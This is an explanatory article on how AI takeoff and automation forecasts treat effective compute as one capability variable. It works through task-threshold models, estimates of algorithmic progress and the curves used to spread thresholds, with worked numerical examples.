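# Effective compute as a single capability variable in forecasts of AI automation and takeoff

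## How a forecast is built from one number and a list of task thresholds

Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating point operations, or FLOP) that developers use to train an AI system, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the training algorithms use them. Several forecasters have built models in which this one number represents everything AI can do. In these models, AI can do more kinds of human work as effective compute grows, and the forecaster uses that growth to estimate when full automation will arrive and how long the transition to it will take.

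Three models built for different purposes get from AI progress to automated work in nearly the same way, which can be described in a few lines. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), works out what happens to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task a person can. *GATE* (2025), built by the research group Epoch AI, simulates a world economy in which AI investment, automation and growth feed one another.

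### The threshold rule

Davidson writes effective compute as a product:

effective compute = software × physical compute

"Software" here is a single multiplier for the quality of algorithms, with those of 2020 as the baseline. If the algorithms of 2025 reach the same result with a tenth of the operations, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOP in 2020. Unless a modeller specifies otherwise, effective compute refers to the largest training run. Physical compute is the money spent on the run times the FLOP each dollar buys, so effective compute can grow through better algorithms, better chips or bigger budgets, and the three growth rates add. Growth is fast enough that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. The software multiplier is hard to estimate, but the basic structure of the forecast requires only that effective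 compute increases.

The other input is a list of tasks. Each has a task threshold, θ, which is the level of effective compute, E, at which AI becomes able to do the task. AI can do a task when, and only when, E ≥ θ.

To get the automated share, the fraction of tasks AI can do, add up the tasks whose thresholds lie at or below E and divide by the total. In statistical terms the thresholds form a distribution along the effective-compute scale, the threshold distribution, and the automated share is its cumulative distribution function:

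automated share at E = F(E) = fraction of tasks with θ ≤ E

Korinek and Suh give the simplest form of the rule. They order tasks by computational complexity and set a rising "automation index" on that scale. Either machines or people can do the tasks below the index, but only people can do those above it. Korinek and Suh prefer to rate a task by the compute a machine needs to perform it, while Davidson rates it by the compute needed to train a machine that can, but the arithmetic is the same.

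Two words in the rule need pinning down. One is "can". Davidson counts a task as one AI could "readily" perform if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their workflows and could make them within a year. That is a statement about what AI makes possible, and actual use may lag well behind it. (Davidson's headline figures also require enough computing capacity to run AI on all the work in question.)

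The forecast also depends on what counts as a "task". A list that is complete today will look incomplete if the economy keeps inventing new kinds of work, as it always has. Korinek and Suh respond by dividing work into very small tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of old tasks, such as deciding what output one wants, drafting a request, reading the reply, and judging whether to try again. They argue that innovation recombines a fixed stock of such "atomistic" tasks, so the list can stay fixed while job titles change. This is coherent but hard to apply, because official job statistics describe work at the level of "teach theories of economics" and nobody has a complete list of atomistic tasks.

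### Ten tasks, worked by hand

An example economy has ten equally important tasks, A to J. Tasks A and B have thresholds of 10³² effective FLOP. The thresholds for the other eight rise in steps of half an OOM (a factor of about 3.2), reaching 10³⁶ for J, the hardest. Effective compute is 10³² FLOP in year 0 and grows by half an OOM a year.

| Year | Effective compute (power of ten) | Newly within reach | Automated share |
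|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | A, B | 20% |
| 1 | 32.5 | C | 30% |
| 2 | 33.0 | D | 40% |
| 3 | 33.5 | E | 50% |
| 4 | 34.0 | F | 60% |
| 5 | 34.5 | G | 70% |
| 6 | 35.0 | H | 80% |
| 7 | 35.5 | I | 90% |
| 8 | 36.0 | J | 100% |

Going from 20% to 100% automation takes eight years, because it requires four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute, which grows by half an OOM a year. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10³² effective FLOP and AI that can perform all of them requires 10³⁶. He calls the difference the effective FLOP gap. In a simple calculation, growth starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to about 0.4, averaging about 0.5, so takeoff lasts roughly eight years. The full model gives about five years on the same best guesses, mainly because it includes a feedback that the table leaves out: the automated tasks include AI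 research, so growth speeds up during takeoff.

The example so far weights all ten tasks equally for simplicity. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and other modellers count tasks or hours. If task J accounts for 28% of the value and each of the other nine for 8%, the automated share starts at 16%, climbs to 72% by year 7, and jumps to 100% in year 8, even though the task thresholds are unchanged. Anyone comparing two forecasts of "50% automation" therefore needs to know whether each one measures a share of tasks, hours or economic value.

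### What the rule commits a modeller to

The blogger Scott Alexander described Davidson's framework as one that "ranks all current and future AIs on a one-dimensional scale". Under this one-dimensional assumption, a single number determines which tasks AI can do. In the ten-task economy, there are 1,024 possible combinations of tasks an AI can and cannot do, but the assumption permits only ten of them: no tasks, A and B, A to C, and so on up to the full set.

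The order of automation therefore never changes. If E is preparing a tax return and H is running a marketing campaign, AI automates tax returns first in every scenario, however much people invest and whichever tasks they target. *GATE* acknowledges in a footnote that economic incentives can alter the timing of automation in the model but not its order. Tripling marketers' wages might draw more money into AI and bring H forward, but it would bring A to G forward as well.

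In such a forecast, an AI with more effective compute can also do every task its predecessor could. The scale therefore can't represent a new model that writes better software but worse legal letters than the old one.

The last commitment is that two AIs with the same effective compute can do the same things. Even if one developer trained on laboratory protocols and another on court records, the rule assigns their AIs the same set of tasks when their effective compute is equal. Because software enters as one multiplier, a technique that helps only with mathematics must count either as progress on everything or as no progress. Davidson allows for some specialisation by defining AGI so that it could be "many narrow AIs working together", and remarks that the model fits this reading better than that of a single general system. On this reading, effective compute determines what the field as a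 whole could build at a given moment, and individual systems may specialise, but the order in which tasks are automated stays fixed.

Under the threshold rule, the tasks that are hard for machines can differ from those that are hard for people. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software could not outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person does until the 2010s, an example from Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The rule fits this history if multiplication has a very low threshold and cat-outlining a much higher one. A modeller who ranks tasks by the schooling or pay they demand of people will get the list wrong, but that error comes from the ranking rather than the threshold rule.

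The main reasons to accept such a strong assumption are that it makes the model tractable and that compute has a good record as a predictor. *GATE* treats effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, meaning that anyone who knows it needs to know nothing else about the AI. Research on scaling laws supports this, finding that simple functions of compute predict an AI system's performance remarkably well. This is good evidence that AI improves overall as effective compute rises, but weaker evidence that tasks follow a fixed order, since average performance can improve smoothly even if the order of individual tasks changes considerably. *GATE* also lists as a limitation that its tasks differ only in complexity, with no distinction between manual and cognitive work or between routine and non-routine work, even though AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world.

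### Why only gaps and growth rates matter

A figure like 10³⁶ FLOP carries no information on its own about dates or order, though it looks like a measurement and both critics and admirers tend to focus on it. If we rename 10³² "level 0" and 10³⁶ "level 8", with one level for every half OOM, the table above is unchanged: effective compute rises one level a year and reaches J's threshold in year 8. Any relabelling that keeps larger numbers larger gives the same result, because E ≥ θ holds exactly when the same inequality holds between the relabelled values.

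Changing the base year is a relabelling of this kind. Davidson's thresholds are in FLOP as used by 2020 algorithms. If 2025 algorithms are ten times as efficient, the top threshold of 10³⁶ becomes 10³⁵ in 2025 FLOP. The effective compute of every training run falls by the same factor, so the ratio between run and threshold doesn't change.

What does carry information is that distance, together with the speed of travel:

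years until a task falls = (OOMs between today's effective compute and the threshold) ÷ (OOMs gained per year)

Moving every threshold up by two OOMs while compute grows as before delays the automation of every task in the ten-task economy by four years, but the passage from 20% to 100% still takes eight. The date of full automation depends on how far the thresholds are from current compute, while the length of takeoff depends on the gaps between them, so an analyst can be badly wrong about one and right about the other.

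An error in the growth rate changes both the estimated arrival date and the length of takeoff. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, the early forecasts had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, but the true figure was about 10.7-fold, chiefly because algorithms improved much faster than expected. These rates equal 0.56 and 1.03 OOMs a year. The 10³⁶ threshold is 11.5 OOMs above a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Davidson's example of one already done. Reaching it takes about 21 years at the slower rate and about 11 at the faster one. With the same thresholds, the faster rate also shortens the eight-year takeoff in the table to just under four years. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the estimated date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

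### Where the models came from

Forecasting AI progress from compute trends is decades older than the term "effective compute". In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina's detection of edges and motion. He reasoned that the brain is some 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. He extrapolated the falling price of computing and expected machines that powerful to be cheap in the 2020s.

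That calculation has only one threshold, the whole brain, but the same paper also contains a metaphor with many. Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He wrote that "advancing computer performance is like water slowly flooding the landscape." If the water level is effective compute, altitude is the task threshold and the flooded fraction of the land is the automated share, this is the full threshold rule, some 25 years before Davidson attached numbers to it.

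The inventor Ray Kurzweil worked from the same kind of curve. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers by speed per unit of cost and found that the doubling time shrank from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by its end. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil expected that a thousand dollars would buy the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second within about twenty years, but he acknowledged that it was more controversial whether the software would exist. His caveat points to a gap in the early forecasts, which tracked hardware and had no term for better algorithms.

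In the 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, rather than to run a brain's worth of operations, and converted algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. A summary by Epoch AI describes compute as a "proxy" for the question of when such AI will arrive. The requirement was very uncertain, so Cotra spread probability over several guesses, most of them taken from biology, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. The report still forecast only one event, so what AI could do below the final threshold had no effect on the date.

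Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the 20% milestone and filled in the tasks between it and 100%. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the model's two sources as Cotra's framework and existing economic models of automation, such as that of Aghion, Jones and Jones. In the resulting model, partial automation can speed up both research and the economy before AGI arrives. Thresholds are slightly lower for research on chips and algorithms than for the wider economy, so the same level of effective compute automates a different share of tasks in each.

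Korinek and Suh's version of the rule comes from economics. It builds on work by Zeira in 1998 and by Acemoglu and Restrepo in 2018, in which machines can take over some tasks and people keep the rest. Korinek and Suh added the compute interpretation and a close look at what happens near full automation. Their automation index grows at a rate set outside the model. In *GATE*, by contrast, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and training to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, and effective compute follows from those choices. *GATE* also counts extra computation used to run a model. In one illustrative setting, using 100 times as much computation to run a model counts as a tenfold increase in its training compute. Even with this adjustment, effective compute is a single number and tasks are automated in a single order.

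The most recent model in the line, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), bases its threshold on time horizons instead of the brain. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually one half. The model extrapolates time horizons to set the effective compute needed to fully automate coding. Its builders argue that AI's measured performance is now better evidence about this requirement than comparisons with the brain. They also model research taste separately from coding, so an AI project can be far along in one and behind in the other. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

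## Measuring effective compute, and where one multiplier fails

Forecasters multiply two quantities to get effective compute, but they can count only one of them, physical compute. It is the number of chips in a training run, times their speed, times how long they run. One Nvidia H100, the chip that *GATE* uses as its benchmark, costs about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year. A hundred of them running for a year would supply the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Davidson's example training run.

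Researchers have to infer the software factor. They fix a score, find how much compute the best algorithms of successive years needed to reach it, and take the ratio, which is called the compute-equivalent gain. A new algorithm has a gain of f over an old one if it matches the old one's performance with 1/f of the compute. A forecast with a single software multiplier assumes that f is the same for every score, task and size of training run.

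### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image recognition. By 2019, training a network to the level of AlexNet, the breakthrough system of 2012, took 44 times less compute. They also observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, and later forecasters use this multiplicative form for effective compute.

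Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate for language in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used data on 230 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and year. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Forecasters have relied heavily on that figure, but the data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length before they answer.

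A more recent estimate uses the prices people pay to run models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens (word fragments) each model used on a test to calculate the cost of running the whole test. They then estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

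Some of that fall comes from shrinking profit margins and cheaper hardware. To exclude the effect of margins, *The Price of Progress* looks only at open-weight models, which any company can host, and finds a 4.6-fold fall a year. Dividing by the annual improvement in hardware prices, about 1.4-fold, leaves 3.2-fold a year for algorithms, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The figure for competition mathematics is 3.3-fold. These results depend heavily on the choice of sample. If every open-weight model counts, including those that an earlier rival had already beaten, the same calculation for GPQA Diamond gives 0.85, which means no progress. *The Price of Progress* attributes this to many developers optimising for other things, such as speed.

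The table below adds each rate to the 4.1-fold annual growth in physical compute that Sevilla and Roldán estimated for notable models in 2024. The last column shows how long effective compute then takes to grow by four OOMs, which is Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Software gain per year | Years to gain four OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level image recognition | 1.7× | 4.7 |
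| Ho and colleagues | Language-model loss | 2.8× (1.8 to 5.3) | 3.8 (3.0 to 4.6) |
| *The Price of Progress* | GPQA Diamond score | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.6 (2.8 to 5.0) |

The three central estimates are within about a year of one another, partly because physical compute accounts for more than half of the growth in every row. A single study's interval is as wide as the spread between studies. The last row also extrapolates, because it applies a rate for running models to training them. Some modellers combine the measures instead of choosing one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives half the weight to inference prices and a sixth to each of three other estimates.

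### A factor that grows with the size of the run

According to Ho and colleagues, language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. (Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold, so a modeller who calculates a software factor this way from published improvements will overestimate it.) With figures from the literature for better data and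 other changes, the total gain was still under 100-fold.

Most of the missing gains appeared in experiments that varied the size of the training run. Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows, so their advantage widens. The advantage was 7.9-fold for an easy loss target, 29-fold for a harder one, and about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolating to 2023 levels gives 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers split compute between model size and training data, adds another 3.7-fold gain that also depends on scale.

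Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. Scale-dependent changes account for 1,309-fold, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version of the paper attributed 2,700-fold out of 6,930-fold to them. The share barely changed between versions but the total halved, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating so far from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The newer total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because Whitfill argued in 2025 that bigger budgets and better algorithms tended to arrive together, which could inflate Ho and colleagues' estimate by about an order of magnitude.

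If the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, the software factor for a given year varies with the size of the training run. Over a decade, better algorithms gave developers at the frontier a gain of thousands-fold, but gave a developer training at 10¹⁶ FLOP perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would deliver through cheaper hardware in the same period.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% when measured against ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who extrapolates the 63% assumes that future gains over today's algorithms will come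 as fast as past gains over LSTMs, which are now obsolete.

This matters most if growth in physical compute slows. In Davidson's product of physical compute and software efficiency, software keeps improving at its own rate when the chip supply stalls. But if much of the measured software gain came from running known algorithms on bigger machines, that part of the gain would stall too.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees with this argument about the direction of the effect but disputes its size. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in physical compute or human researchers. In his made-up example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. Someone who always compares new models with the old design will see the gain rise from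 1.1-fold to 4-fold as runs get bigger, and will record steady software progress even though nobody has invented anything. Comparing this quarter's algorithms with last quarter's at the current run size would instead record the 4-fold gain once, when it arrives.

Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months, in which case the distortion in their figures is small. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. A comparison that spans a decade, like Ho and colleagues', is much more vulnerable to this distortion.

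### Perplexity as a yardstick

Another weakness of the older estimates is that they hold loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fixed. Two leading laboratories discussed loss publicly in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a metric that developers could compare and use to inform shared safety standards, and published figures for OpenAI's own models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

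To convert a drop in loss into compute, a forecaster needs the scaling curve for the same data. On a typical curve, each further drop of the same size takes more compute than the last, so effective compute did not necessarily grow seven times faster.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and so leaves out reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which it practises tasks such as coding and science problems. The other two, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, are that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train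 or test, and that a cap would push them towards RL, which may be more dangerous.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, offer a deliberately crude example of shifting the number. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives no probability to something that does occur in the text. Gaming and bad incentives are problems for a regulator. A forecaster who only wants to know where AI stands has less to fear from them, but does have to worry about the missing RL, as these figures from oaoage show:

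| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

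A software factor estimated at fixed loss includes almost none of the gain from such changes. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though with much higher running costs. In the ten-task economy, where effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, leaving out a factor of ten makes every predicted date two years too late.

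GPT-4.5 is a harder case because it has the lowest loss of the four models but a lower index score than o1 or o3. Loss and the index therefore rank the models differently. Rescaling could account for an unusual curve between loss and ability, but not for a difference in order.

One response is to hold ability fixed instead of loss. Epoch AI does this by combining a capabilities index with data on training compute, then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. This method captures gains from RL, but it assumes that results on different tasks can be placed on one scale. Another drawback is that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while loss has remained informative.

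### Ability bought at run time

A reasoning model gets part of its ability by computing for longer on each answer, so the size of its training run understates what it can do. *GATE* handles this with a multiplier for inference, the computation that goes into running a trained model:

compute that determines ability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is the factor by which the developer scales inference, and m is the number of OOMs of inference that replace one OOM of training. *GATE* puts m between 1 and 2. The tenfold gain from 100 times the inference, mentioned earlier, assumes that m is 2. If m is 1, the gain is hundredfold. The two gains differ by one OOM, so at half an OOM of growth a year, the choice of m moves the dates of the affected tasks by two years.

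A single technique, such as generating many answers and keeping the best, can shift at most one or two OOMs of compute between training and inference, and combining techniques rarely shifts more than a few. Tasks beyond that range require a larger training run. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the model freely, but every use of the model requires more inference. *GATE* therefore lets each task use extra inference compute up to the maximum, without adding the expense to tasks that don't need it.

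The formula gives every task the same m, but there is some evidence against this. *The Price of Progress* compares how fast the best scores rose before and after adjusting for the cost of running the test. The unadjusted trend was 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, but only 14% faster on competition mathematics and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Heavier spending at run time therefore accompanied much of the progress on science questions but little of it in coding or mathematics. The coding sample is small, but a modeller has no particular reason to expect one exchange rate between training and inference to hold across all work.

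### Unequal price falls

If a single multiplier captured software progress, the compute needed for every fixed level of ability would fall at the same rate. Prices are an imperfect stand-in for compute, but they allow a rough test. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of matching older models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores they tracked, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

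The price of matching an earlier model's performance has fallen at different rates for different models and benchmarks. Matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of about 860-fold in almost three years. Matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and 12 cents in December 2024, a fall of about 60-fold in seven months.

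The fastest price declines in this range all come from the most recent year of data, and Epoch AI is unsure whether they will persist. Prices per token also understate the cost of using reasoning models, which use more tokens for each answer. *The Price of Progress* accounts for this by measuring the cost of running the whole test. It finds slower declines overall, but the rates still vary widely. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

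Cheaper hardware can't explain an eighteenfold difference, since it helps strong and weak models alike. Competition among sellers explains some of it, though prices also fell faster at higher scores among open-weight models, where margins are thin. In these data, the rate of price decline varies most with the level of ability. The average rate is almost the same for science questions and competition mathematics, so the data are stronger evidence against using one multiplier across levels of difficulty than across those two subjects.

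### The defence of the abstraction, and a worked test

*GATE* concedes much of this, describing effective compute as a simplification that reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and doesn't capture how improvements vary with scale. Effective compute also leaves out data supply and quality, and the difference between serial and parallel computation. If each step of a job depends on the previous one, a million chips won't finish it a million times faster than one chip, but a FLOP total doesn't reflect this.

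A single multiplier also doesn't distinguish software advances that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that make new abilities possible. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, mostly does the first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that teaching a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

*GATE* defends effective compute on the grounds already given, that compute has a good record as a predictor and that a single number is tractable. Adjusting for software also improves on raw FLOP, which counts an operation in 2012 the same as one in 2023. Giving each task its own software factor would require a separate rate of progress for each task, and nobody has the data to estimate those rates.

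A small example shows how large an error the shortcut can cause. Suppose a new training method is equivalent to 10 times as much compute for writing software and twice as much for drafting contracts. When it arrives, both tasks have thresholds two OOMs above the largest training run, and effective compute otherwise grows by half an OOM a year. The method closes one OOM of the gap for software, leaving one OOM, or two years. For contracts it closes 0.3 OOMs, leaving 1.7, or 3.4 years. A modeller with one multiplier has to average the gains. The natural average for factors that multiply is the geometric mean, √(10 × 2) ≈ 4.5, or 0.65 OOMs.

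| Task | Gain from the method | Actual wait | Forecast with one factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 10× | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 0.7 years too late |
| Drafting contracts | 2× | 3.4 years | 2.7 years | 0.7 years too early |

The ordinary average of 6 gives a forecast of 2.4 years for both, which is 0.4 years too late for software and a year too early for contracts.

The geometric mean gets the average date exactly right, which supports *GATE*'s defence for aggregates, but it can still get the order wrong. If the threshold for software is half an OOM higher, the single-factor forecast has contracts automated after 2.7 years and software after 3.7. In fact, software is automated first, after 3.0 years, and contracts after 3.4.

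The errors also grow if new methods keep improving the same task most. Suppose a method like this one arrives every year, physical compute adds half an OOM a year, and both thresholds are six OOMs away. AI can then write software after 4 years and draft contracts after 7.5, but the averaged factor gives 5.2 years for both. Full automation requires both tasks, so the forecast puts it more than two years too early. The forecast also has both tasks automated at the same time, when they are really automated three and a half years apart.

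## Choosing how task thresholds are spread

Forecasters can use effective compute and its growth rate to work out how fast AI is moving along the scale, but to get dates they also need to know where the task thresholds lie. Nobody can observe most of these thresholds, because most belong to tasks that no AI can yet do. Modellers therefore choose a curve that links effective compute to the share of tasks automated, and fit it to whatever evidence they can find. The curve's steepness affects predicted economic growth as well as predicted dates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that a lot of automation in a short period could by itself push growth above 30% a year, at least temporarily.

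Forecasts use straight lines, S-curves and long tails. These curves differ most in the fraction of the remaining work that each further OOM of effective compute automates. On a straight line, that fraction rises until no work is left. On an S-curve, it rises and then levels off, and on a Pareto long tail it is constant.

### A straight line between two levels

Davidson's effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude, measured from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Automating a fifth of cognitive work would add roughly $10 trillion a year to output, since labour earns about half of the $100 trillion world GDP.

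Davidson uses several kinds of evidence to estimate the size of the gap, and the estimates vary widely. One upper limit comes from what AI could not do in 2023. He judged that a training run of 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest at the time, would still be too small for 20% automation. If full automation takes 10³⁶, the gap is less than nine OOMs.

Comparing language models suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude (OOMs). GPT-3's training run was roughly 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses from the difference in their abilities that two more jumps of that size, a factor of 90,000 or almost five OOMs, might cross the gap. Trends in test scores also suggested that, as models grew, they would solve some language benchmarks about four OOMs before others, and tasks in the economy vary more than benchmarks do.

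Evidence from biology suggests a smaller gap. A human brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" in his own word, to a brain ten times larger and gets about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so this argument puts the gap at two OOMs. Its weakness is that AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a limited system could automate many tasks long before AI can do the rest.

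If firms find it hard to reorganise a job around an AI that can do only part of it, they may gain little until AI can do nearly all of it, which would narrow the gap. But the hardest tasks may require training in which each attempt lasts a month instead of ten seconds. A month is about 260,000 times as long, so the gap would exceed five OOMs.

Davidson's four-OOM gap is a compromise among these arguments, and he considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. At half an OOM a year, that range implies a takeoff of 2 to 16 years. The median gap in his simulations is lower, about 3.3 OOMs, because some runs draw a low requirement for full automation, which leaves no room below it for a wide gap.

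*GATE* uses an explicit straight line on a logarithmic scale:

automated share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (OOMs climbed since the starting level ÷ width of the gap in OOMs)

Here f₀ is the share that machines can already do, 10% by default (range 5% to 20%). Full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP (range 10³³ to 10⁴¹). *GATE* sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and full automation. That distance is 10.8 OOMs and the default fraction is 0.55, so the gap is 5.9 OOMs. The share starts to rise at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP, and each OOM after that automates another 15% of all tasks. A line through Davidson's two points gives 20% per OOM.

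A reader who compares the two gaps should first check where each one starts. *GATE*'s equation measures from the initial 10%, while Davidson measures from 20%. By his definition, *GATE*'s default gap is about 5.3 OOMs. (*GATE*'s own appendix describes the starting point both ways.)

The initial shares also mean different things. *GATE* estimates its 10% from world spending on computing and a study of how automation changed American work between 1987 and 2017, so that figure mostly reflects older technology. Davidson looked at AI companies' revenues in 2023 and concluded that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

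*GATE* describes its evidence for the gap as weak. It reasons that a decade of scaling adds about five OOMs and that other researchers expect substantial automation within a decade. It uses a straight line for convenience, and its software would accept any other curve. The straight line has the strong implication that the hardest tenth of tasks takes no more OOMs to automate than any other tenth.

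### An S-curve that never reaches 100%

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a forecast with a different curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* covers only the tasks involved in AI research and development. Its automated share follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, in the logarithm of effective compute. The curve is easiest to work with as odds, meaning the automated share f divided by the share left to people:

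f ÷ (1 − f) = (E ÷ E_half)^v

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so this factor is between 4.5 and 67.

Kwa chose a logistic curve partly because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 100%. Another argument for the curve is the intuition that, once AI does more than half of the research, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. A logistic curve comes close to this when the automated share is high.

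To see what the curve implies, take a share of 35% in January 2026, near the middle of Kwa's range of 25% to 50%. The odds are 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54. At 99% they are 99, so they have to rise 184-fold. In natural logarithms that is a distance of 5.21. Kwa has software improving 5-fold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold, or 2.56 in natural logarithms. Without any feedback from automation to research:

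years from 35% to 99% = (5.21 ÷ 2.56) × 1/v ≈ 2.03 × 1/v

| Slowness (1/v) | Factor of effective compute from 50% to 73% | OOMs from 35% to 99% | Years from 35% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 2.8 | 16 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 4.2 | 67 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The date of 99% automation is therefore early 2029, autumn 2031 or mid-2034. In Kwa's full model, the median is 2032, because AI speeds up software research while compute growth slows after 2029.

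The slowness, 1/v, affects the forecast date much more than the starting share does. With 1/v at 2.8, starting from 25% gives 6.2 years and starting from 50% gives 5.0. Varying the starting share across its whole range moves the date by little more than a year, while varying 1/v across its range moves it by five and a half years. But the value of 1/v is uncertain. Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses" and notes that David Rein, who worked on METR's time-horizon research, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2.

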